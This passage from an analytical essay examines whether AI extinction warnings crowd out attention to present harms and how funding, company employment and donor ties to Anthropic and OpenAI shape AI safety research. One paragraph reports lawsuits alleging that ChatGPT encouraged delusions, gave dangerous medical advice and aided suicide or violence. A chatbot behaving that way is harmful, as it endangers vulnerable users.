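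Even perfectly consistent results would be weak evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. Reading about extinction did not make them miss an article about biased software, as it might for newspaper readers. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could be very worried about all of them, while a legislator has to decide which bill comes first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutions, funding and regulators.

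### What newspapers printed

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% mentioned legal risks and threats to rights, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks. A language model sorted the articles. In a check against human judgement, it put about 15% of the summarised harms in a plainly wrong category, but errors on that scale could not reverse the order of the three categories.

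These figures are totals for the whole period, so they do not show whether coverage of present harms slowed after the extinction statement of May 2023. They also count a front-page story and a short item on an inside page equally. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) tracks a debate over time, using 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. After ChatGPT came out, pieces about short-term risks increased more than pieces about long-term risks. Over the whole period, 31 pieces were about short-term risks and 11 were about long-term risks, and politicians wrote none of the 11. Sweden is a small country, but it was a likely place to find distraction, because the Swedish physicist Max Tegmark had initiated the letter calling for a pause.

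Extinction may also be a poor subject for holding the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that messages about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for campaign organisations, which have a practical interest in knowing what works. The paper dates from November 2025, though, ten months before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the subject of extinction to millions of people.

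### What legislators discussed

When American legislators discuss AI risk, they mostly discuss present harms. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of 18 state committees set up to study AI. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of the reports, and systems that work worse for some groups of people came up in half. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that appeared in 48% of the academic papers used for comparison. Some committees may have finished before extinction warnings became prominent, which would make the omission less informative.

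The same reports treated AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and 11 of the 18 committees gave economic growth as a reason for their work. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found something similar in six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including the one at which Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency. Senators adopted three ideas that came up repeatedly in the industry's testimony: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies had to lead it. Leach argues that these ideas pushed current harms aside. Extinction was not one of the three, even though Altman, Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio all testified.

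Leach looked for shared beliefs about technology and did not measure the effect of the extinction warnings. Still, the hearings suggest that optimism about AI also competes for attention with present harms, which the distraction argument leaves out. A senator who expects AI to cure cancer has a reason to tolerate a biased hiring program, whether or not they fear extinction.

The European AI Act offers better evidence of distraction. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models to the Commission's original proposal, including requiring makers of the most powerful ones to assess severe risks. These rules aimed at future dangers took effect on time in August 2025. Three months later the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, which would delay many of the protections against present harms. But the Commission's reasons were that technical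 standards were not ready and that companies needed simpler rules, and business groups would have made the same complaints if nobody had mentioned extinction.

State attorneys general have pursued present harms even while extinction warnings were most prominent. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases aided suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The October suits came a month after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown.

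The calls for a slowdown did not protect OpenAI from this kind of accountability, if that was their purpose. But lawsuits are a weak test of whether extinction warnings distract from present harms, because prosecutors rely on existing laws and don't need legislators' time. Distraction would be more likely to keep legislators from writing new laws on chatbots.

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

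The first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, is the clearest case of officials putting extreme risks first. The UK government focused on two dangers, misuse of advanced models and loss of control over them. It said that this was "not to minimise the wider societal risks", and pointed to work on other harms at bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. The summit still covered present harms. One roundtable dealt with crime, elections and global inequality, and the countries' joint declaration mentioned bias and privacy.

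In July 2023, before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies AI's effects on society, objected to the term "frontier model", meaning a model more capable than any in use. He said the term excluded existing models from "governance, regulation, and attention", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The summit had a limited number of sessions, so the time spent on loss of control probably came partly from time that could have gone to present harms.

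Later events are harder to reconcile with the distraction claim. If extinction warnings had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have received more attention once extinction left the agenda. The 2024 summit in Seoul turned towards the use of AI across the economy, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, and the 2025 summit in Paris replaced "safety" in its title with "action" and featured spending plans. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, judged that governments' appetite for significant regulation had waned.

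At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 89 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration that recommends wider access to AI, training for workers and voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". It also omits "bias", "discrimination" and "privacy". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which works on the power of technology companies, called the agenda "AI-industry approved" in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

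Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, argue that societal impact was never central to the summits and has now been sidelined along with safety. They also report that the organisers in New Delhi left civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. A supporter of the distraction claim could reply that Bletchley accustomed governments to treating those executives as the experts, and that governments continued to do so after the summits moved away from safety. That is possible, but extinction warnings would then be at most an early contributor to a change that the promise of growth explains more simply.

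### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely largely on a 2023 study by Grunewald for evidence that concern about extinction and concern about present harms can grow together. Grunewald examined five kinds of evidence and found none of them conclusive. He worked in AI governance, closer to the safety side, and published the study on an online forum for effective altruists. Many of the forum's readers fund or work on existential risk, so they would welcome a finding that their work does not harm other causes.

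On policy, Grunewald pointed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It came five months after the extinction statement and still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, whose research had exposed errors in facial analysis software, called the order "quite comprehensive".

Grunewald used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount. These estimates assume that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic. An AI story in the news could easily have driven both.

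Several prominent critics of the AI industry also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge of extinction coverage in spring 2023. This is weaker evidence of interest in present harms than it seems, because reporters who wanted a sceptic's view of extinction would have called the same people. Someone who began following Timnit Gebru after reading her reply to the pause letter may have learned more about that dispute than about biased software.

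Grunewald's comparison with environmentalism is also largely inconclusive. Climate change has taken much attention that might have gone to air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Yet air pollution's share of deaths fell in rich and middle-income countries over the same decades, though it might have fallen faster if climate change had not competed for attention.

Grants are more informative, because funders with limited budgets have to choose what to support. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. That is about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under its previous grant. Ford's support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms,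 but didn't say over how many years.

These foundations evidently did not abandon AI ethics for AI safety, at least in the first months. Large grants take a long time to arrange, though, so the foundations may have started planning some of them before the warnings became prominent. The money now going to AI safety would also not necessarily have gone to groups like DAIR otherwise. Coefficient Giving's other large commitment is to global health, so a similar donor who lost interest in preventing extinction might well fund malaria programs rather than audits of hiring software.

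The name "AI safety" could still draw attention away from present harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that if the term means only preventing future catastrophes, a project on current systems qualifies only if its researchers can show that it reduces catastrophic risk. As donors and governments put more money into anything called AI safety, researchers who study present harms would then have to describe their work as protection against catastrophe or look for support elsewhere.

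## Has funding changed what safety researchers study?

Funders can influence research by backing honest researchers whose work already suits them, a process called industrial selection. This is harder to notice than researchers relabeling their work to win a grant, because those researchers know that money has influenced them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that technology companies can influence research on their products through industrial selection. They draw on *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017), which combines the history of a medical disaster with a mathematical model.

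### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but he warned that the available drugs could also make the heartbeat worse. His team judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to establish, while Joel Morganroth and others judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

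Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method. Those researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became the default even among scientists without company money. When one of them, Robert Winkle, found potentially deadly side effects and began stricter tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial showed in 1989 that the drugs made patients more likely to die, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people or more. The money had not changed the opinion of Morganroth, another funded researcher, who recommended the same method before and after he took it.

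Holman and Bruner then built a simulation in which money cannot persuade anyone. Twenty researchers compare a drug that works 45% of the time with no treatment, which works 50% of the time. Each researcher's method makes either option look somewhat better or worse than it is. They run trials of whichever option they believe in, share the results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Now and then one leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of a remaining researcher, k, with probability

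Eₖ ÷ (the sum of E for all the remaining researchers)

where E is the number of trials a researcher runs in each round. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method exaggerates the drug's success by more than a set margin. The simulated researchers take no notice of who funds them, yet even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the better option. If they all used the same method, the funding had no effect, because the company had nobody to select.

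A simpler example with invented numbers shows how fast this can work. Suppose that half of all safety researchers test models in the laboratory before release and the other half study what happens to users afterwards. Each publishes two papers a year. A funder that prefers laboratory work then pays for assistants and computing, which raises the laboratory researchers' output to four papers each. In every hiring round a quarter of each group leaves, and newcomers join the two groups in proportion to the papers each has published. If s is the laboratory group's share of researchers, its share after the next round is

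0.75s + 0.25 × 4s ÷ [4s + 2(1 − s)]

| Hiring round (invented numbers) | Laboratory share of researchers | Laboratory share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of funding | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 54% | 70% |
| 2 | 58% | 74% |
| 3 | 62% | 77% |
| 4 | 66% | 79% |
| 5 | 69% | 82% |

After five rounds, the laboratory group produces more than four in five papers, although nobody has switched methods or reported a false result. If the funder then withdrew, the group would still have 69% of researchers, because everyone would again publish at the same rate and newcomers would join each group in proportion to its existing size.

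Grants from an independent agency can increase the bias rather than correct it. If an agency rewarded anyone who published at least three papers a year, only the laboratory group would qualify. Two more papers from each member would raise the group's share of the first newcomers from 67% to 75%. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, an agency that rewarded productivity also increased the bias, while one that disregarded company-funded work when assessing applicants reduced it.

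Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the simulated company knows every researcher's leaning in advance, which no real company could. They built a version in which the company starts without this knowledge and learns from results. The company could still move the consensus to the wrong answer, more easily when researchers' methods varied more. A funder that chose projects at random seemed to counteract the bias. They add that an agency can disregard company-funded work only if researchers disclose who paid for it.

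These simulations show that industrial selection can happen, but not that it has happened in AI safety. The comparison with heart drugs is also imperfect. Researchers could be wrong about whether the drugs saved lives, but choosing to study laboratory tests instead of users mainly leaves some questions unanswered. How much is lost depends on how important those questions were.

### What company employees publish

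Employers can shape research more directly than through selection. They decide which research teams exist, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that scientists at technology companies generally need approval to publish. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people, but it disbanded the team ten months later. In this case the company's influence worked against research on existential risk.

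*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of company and university research. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

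Strauss and colleagues used a keyword search and then an OpenAI language model to pick out 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability", 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. This category is broader than AI safety, since it includes bias, privacy and everyday errors. The language model also sorted each paper into one of eight subjects by its title and abstract. The researchers split the credit for papers with authors from several institutions.

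The companies concentrated on testing and alignment (getting a system to behave as people intend). Ethics and bias were far more prominent in university research. Safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had many more citations on safety and reliability than any of the six universities, so their choice of subject probably influences other researchers.

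Strauss and colleagues searched separately for papers on high-stakes uses and risks of deployed AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any of these in the title or abstract. These are percentages of all the generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so they don't measure how much safety research addresses deployment.

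The individual topics are more revealing than the totals. The rates below are the study's counts divided by each group's total output, which was 1,527 papers for companies and 3,578 for universities after credit was split.

| Topic | Company papers | Per 1,000 | University papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 16 | 28 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 6 | 53 | 15 |
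| Finance | 9 | 6 | 36 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 5 | 53 | 15 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 7 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Companies published on inaccuracy at twice the universities' rate, but on misinformation at only about a third of the universities' rate. This is the pattern one would expect if commercial interest guided the choice of topic, because inaccuracy annoys paying customers while misinformation mostly hurts other people. However, the numbers are small, and the two groups hardly differ on persuasion and flattery, which can keep users coming back.

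The keywords were also crude. Any paper with the word "financial" in its abstract counted as a finance paper, and the language model had classed only 18% of the finance papers as safety research. The keywords would have missed a study of people who fall in love with chatbots unless its abstract contained a word such as "addictive" or "persuasive".

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology. A company that studied the harm its product does could produce evidence for a plaintiff. They also argue that alignment and testing grew out of philosophical work on existential risk, in which the model itself is the source of danger. In their view, this way of thinking then spread from company laboratories to universities. On this account, part of the pattern comes from beliefs that people held before the companies hired them.

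Lack of data is a third possible cause. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, and outsiders rarely see those records. This would explain why universities publish so little on deployed systems, but it would not explain why the companies, which have the data, publish even less. Some of the companies' work may be unpublished, since they revise their models in response to users' experience. Google DeepMind has also been publishing less, possibly for competitive reasons.

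University researchers favoured laboratory work too, so company salaries can't be the whole reason for the preference. When Strauss and colleagues had two language models sort the papers on testing, only 15–35% dealt substantively with systems in use, and the share was about the same for companies and universities.

The study, from the AI Disclosures Project, recommends that companies disclose more data to outside researchers. Its funders were the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. They may have chosen researchers who already thought that deployed AI was neglected, just as industry funders may choose researchers who already share their priorities. The study's counts can be checked whether or not its funders did this.

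### Company grants to outside researchers

Companies also pay researchers they do not employ. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for this funding in the acknowledgements of almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers that listed company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data.

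Company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no funding. Industrial selection depends on this kind of visibility, because newcomers tend to learn from prominent researchers. But the companies may have picked people who would have been prominent anyway. The correlation between type of funding and citations was also weak, at 0.133. The paper treats this as 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, or about 2%.

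The paper's full title also attributes "greater insularity" to company-funded research, but its figures barely support this. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than average, while publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each cited their own group by an even larger margin. The range of subjects also differed little. Company-funded papers made 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for unfunded ones.

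Acknowledgements also leave out much of the funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people to whom Meta had publicly awarded grants or fellowships, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Company money has therefore reached AI ethics as well as technical research. None of these figures covers AI safety separately, so the evidence that company grants have changed what safety researchers study is much weaker than the evidence about company employees.

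### Safety and ethics researchers seldom write together

In the industrial selection model, a method spreads because newcomers learn it from the people around them. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate safety and ethics researchers are from each other. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. Their safety category includes the security and reliability of present systems.

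Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship steps between authors. Five steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

Their claim that contact between the communities depends on a tiny elite is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 53% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. Most of that concentration therefore reflects the structure of the whole network, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

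The near-equal number of safety and ethics papers counts against the idea that safety money has crowded ethics out of academic publishing. It isn't conclusive, because two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics and the study leaves out preprints, where much safety research first appears. Roytburg and Miller, who paid for the work themselves, did not test whether funding caused the division between the two communities. They list separate funding streams, conferences and university departments among the institutions that sustain it. If each community has its own donors and trains its own newcomers, selection could operate inside both without either noticing.

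### Money and papers out of step

If philanthropists had steered the field, one might expect papers on a topic to increase after it received grants. A public timeline compiled in 2026 allows a rough comparison. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including 79 grants worth $764 million, alongside keyword counts of preprints on 23 research topics.

The timeline lists almost no funding before 2014. After that, a topic's share of grants often differed from its share of papers. Papers on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the timeline lists only about $1 million in grants for the topic. That is 37 times the field's average number of papers per grant dollar. But policy work and the highly theoretical research that MIRI pioneered had a larger share of grants than of papers.

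Interpretability probably had far more funding than the timeline suggests. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote several of the best-known papers, and their salaries don't count as grants. Some large grants also covered several topics, so they can't be assigned to just one in the comparison. The gap is good evidence that donors' grants did not create the boom in interpretability, but company salaries may well have created it.

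The timeline's compiler warns that the event counts reflect how much the compiler recorded, not how much happened, because recent years had much fuller sources. Philosophy and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, but the earlier figure represents only six of nine events, so the percentages mean little. The direction of the change is still believable, since the White House was hearing mostly from philosophers and theorists on this subject as late as 2016.

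A similar problem affects the compiler's finding that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The British government's new AI Safety Institute made that a big year for public funding. But over the whole period, the timeline's grants add up to $339 million from governments and $415 million from philanthropists, and some of the government figures are announced budgets that may not have been spent. Any lead governments took was brief, since Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 alone, more than the timeline records from governments in all years combined.

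### Open Philanthropy's technical grants

Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants are the clearest sign of a donor's preference. According to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, it granted $28 million for technical safety research that year, and 68% of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do. The other $9 million or so covered interpretability, robustness, forecasting, training and other work. Technical funding outside evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

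The author spent a few hours on the analysis, classified most grants by name alone, and expected some errors. The analysis also seems incomplete, because Open Philanthropy put its technical safety spending for 2024 at about $50 million, roughly $22 million more than the analysis counted. If none of that $22 million went to evaluations, their share would drop to 38%, which would probably still make them the largest single category.

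Peter Favaloro, who makes grants for technical safety at Open Philanthropy, responded to a complaint that the organisation had given the field surprisingly little support, with perhaps one full-time grantmaker. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers, partly due to the difficulty of hiring technical ones, had limited its giving over the previous year or two. When his colleagues looked for missed opportunities, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

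Favaloro's explanation accounts for the low total but not for the preference for evaluations, though the two may be connected. Open Philanthropy had invited proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks, and in a year with few other grants, grants from that one call could have made up most of the total. Open Philanthropy may also have contributed to the lack of ready projects. The field depended so heavily on its funding that ideas it had passed over in earlier years had little chance of being ready to start in 2024.

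The range of topics widened the following year. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* records a 2025 call for technical proposals worth about $40 million across 21 research areas, with more available if the applications were good enough. Individual organisations have since received sums close to that total. Redwood Research got $36 million in November 2025, and the nonprofit research group FAR.AI announced its own funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Growth of this kind favours groups Coefficient Giving already knows; it says its staff have encouraged grantees, including Redwood, to come back with bigger plans.

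Some of the money goes through a further round of selection at FAR.AI, which distributes grants from a $12 million fund that Open Philanthropy gave it. According to its *Grantmaking* page, FAR.AI could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacked the staff to assess others, though it planned to open the programme to applications. Relying on nominations is a sensible way to avoid bad grants, but it is also close to the policy that increased the bias in Holman and Bruner's simulation, since experts who have already done well decide which researchers can be considered for funding.

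### Do donors favour work that companies can use?

Critics make a plausible case that benchmarks funded for safety research also advance AI capabilities. A company can use a benchmark to find a model's weaknesses and then train the next one to do better. At least two of the grants from Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks went to professors who were developing agents. Donors who wanted to measure a danger may therefore have helped speed up the development of more capable agents.

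The best example of safety research that became commercially useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others used it to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They wanted a way to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. Researchers later applied it to language models, and it became a standard step in making chatbots. The 2026 timeline counts 25 papers on it and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Companies' demand for better products explains that growth much more easily than philanthropy does.

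Regulators need evaluations too, since they can't block a dangerous release without some way of testing for danger. Anthropic's proposed framework would have outside evaluators check developers' own risk assessments. According to the timeline, most of the recent money for evaluations came from governments, including those of Canada, Australia and the United States, presumably because they wanted to understand the companies' products. A donor could reasonably have chosen the same grants whether they hoped to restrain the industry or help it.

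Donors have also paid for work with no obvious commercial use. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI's mathematics for years, and such theoretical research received more money than would be expected from its number of papers. Interpretability can help developers find faults in their models, so it should have received far more than the timeline shows if usefulness to companies had guided the grants. The evidence fits a simpler explanation, that Holden Karnofsky and his allies preferred experiments on existing models for their own reasons. Companies happen to benefit from that preference because they own the models.

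Donors probably have the most influence when people enter the field. Coefficient Giving says that in its early years it mainly funded training and new research centres, and gave grantees much freedom to explore different approaches. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* credits graduates of the mentorship programmes it funds with contributions to interpretability, evaluations and work on loss of control. One of those programmes, MATS, trains more than 100 people a year. In Holman and Bruner's model, newcomers copy whoever is most productive, but in AI safety the donor helps pay for newcomers' training directly.

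Many of these trainees would have chosen the same subjects anyway, and often applied because they were already interested in them. A programme could measure its effect by tracking the applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. If the two groups were working on similar questions five years later, the money would mainly have helped people do what they already wanted.

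## Can organisations funded by AI wealth oppose AI companies?

Researchers may be reluctant to criticise a company whose shares their donor owns, even if the donor lets them choose their subjects. Some of the largest donors to AI safety have owned shares in Anthropic for years, and much more of the field's money may soon come from Anthropic shareholders.

Opposing a company can mean reporting a fault in its model, campaigning for a law it dislikes, or demanding that it stop building more capable systems. A shareholder might happily fund the fault report, which could improve the product, but never a campaign to stop the company building those systems.

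### The OpenAI grant and the board seat

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is the best documented of the ties between donors and companies. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, with no equity in return. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal and expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

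Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Few foundations are this frank, but the disclosure did not separate the people involved. Karnofsky himself took the seat on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the account before Open Philanthropy published it.

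Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the two organisations were mainly exchanging approval, with OpenAI gaining a reputation as a safety project. Open Philanthropy had listed greater legitimacy for safety work among the benefits it expected from such a partnership. The grant gave the field's main funder a reason to hope that a company it had vouched for would turn out well, though as the donor, Open Philanthropy did not become financially dependent on OpenAI.

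Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, the Georgetown centre it funded, joined the board later that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Staff and investors forced his return within five days, and Toner lost her seat. Her ties to Open Philanthropy evidently did not stop her from opposing the head of an AI company, but her seat gave her much less power than it appeared to.

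### Who owned Anthropic, and who went to work there

Three of the biggest donors to AI safety helped finance Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its first large investment round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses invested $500 million the following year, and the administrators of his bankrupt exchange later sold that stake for about $1.3 billion. Moskovitz was also a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, was a full director until 2024.

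Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their personal stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in early 2025, and their spokesman declined to name it, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). As long as the nonprofit keeps the shares, how much it can give away depends on their price. Because it is unnamed, outsiders cannot check whether it funds groups that assess Anthropic.

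On the day Anthropic listed, Moskovitz told the newspaper that the company "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down", an unusual statement from an early investor. He no longer stood to lose money by saying it, so it is better evidence of his opinion than of what a donor with a personal stake would tolerate.

The personal ties go back further than the investments. According to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Dario Amodei explained his charitable giving in a 2010 guest post for GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president. In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for a research post with no authority over grants, and said that people would have to decide for themselves how to weigh his conflict of interest. He added that almost everything he advocated would reduce the value of the shares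 he was exposed to, if it had any effect.

Anthropic hired him in January 2025 without announcing it. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the move in *Fortune* after he updated his LinkedIn profile. Carlsmith (2025) wrote publicly about making the same move that November, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had led the team that examined the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's priorities, and he left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

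These ties can matter even if nobody involved owns shares. A grantmaker may hesitate to fund an attack on a company where former colleagues work and where the grantmaker might later apply for a job. The same job moves also put people who worry about catastrophe inside the company, where they may do more good than an outside critic could. The record shows who moved and when, but not which effect was larger.

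### What the share listings change

In September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, estimated that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he said was four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that the figure is a projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. According to Pollard, a widely read estimate from May by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the addition at $37 billion or more. If 2.5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would match everything Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026.

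Anthropic listed on 19 November. Its seven co-founders are worth about $20 billion each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026), and have pledged 80% of their equity. According to eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), Anthropic says roughly a fifth of its shares will go to public benefit, counting its own fund and the matching of staff gifts.

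Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, but many must wait until spring to sell or give away most of the rest (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). Olson reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its matching programme, which gave early hires three dollars for each dollar they donated. A $1 million gift from an early hire therefore became $4 million. A charity might record the full amount as coming from an individual, although Anthropic supplied three-quarters of it.

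The value of the pledges changed greatly within two days. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives the offer and opening share prices, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the next day's close. The dollar values below scale the founders' pledge and the company's planned fund by those prices.

| | Share price | Founders' pledge | Company fund (5% of shares) |
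|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $112 billion | $75 billion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $150 billion | $101 billion |
| Close, 20 November | $88.91 | $120 billion | $80 billion |

The value of the founders' pledge fell by about $30 billion between the first trade and the next day's close, which is 30 times Coefficient's expected AI grants for the year.

The founders will also keep control of much of the company after giving most of their shares away. Zinner explains that one special share, held by a company the seven founders own, carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. That vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four. A safety group funded by a founder will therefore be taking money from someone who still helps to run the company.

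Anthropic's own fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a nonprofit foundation, it won't have to give away a certain proportion of its assets each year or make its tax returns public. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told AFP that with Anthropic's structure "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its shares for lobbying or political donations. It also intends to keep its work on AI safety mostly inside the company, so outside safety groups may receive little of this money.

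OpenAI's equivalent is the OpenAI Foundation, whose 26% stake in the company was valued at about $130 billion in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that much of this is paper wealth rather than cash available for grants. The foundation can appoint the company's board, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on that board, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). The foundation now also funds AI safety, so a group that applies for a grant is asking people who direct OpenAI to fund work that might restrain the company.

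### How a budget comes to follow a share price

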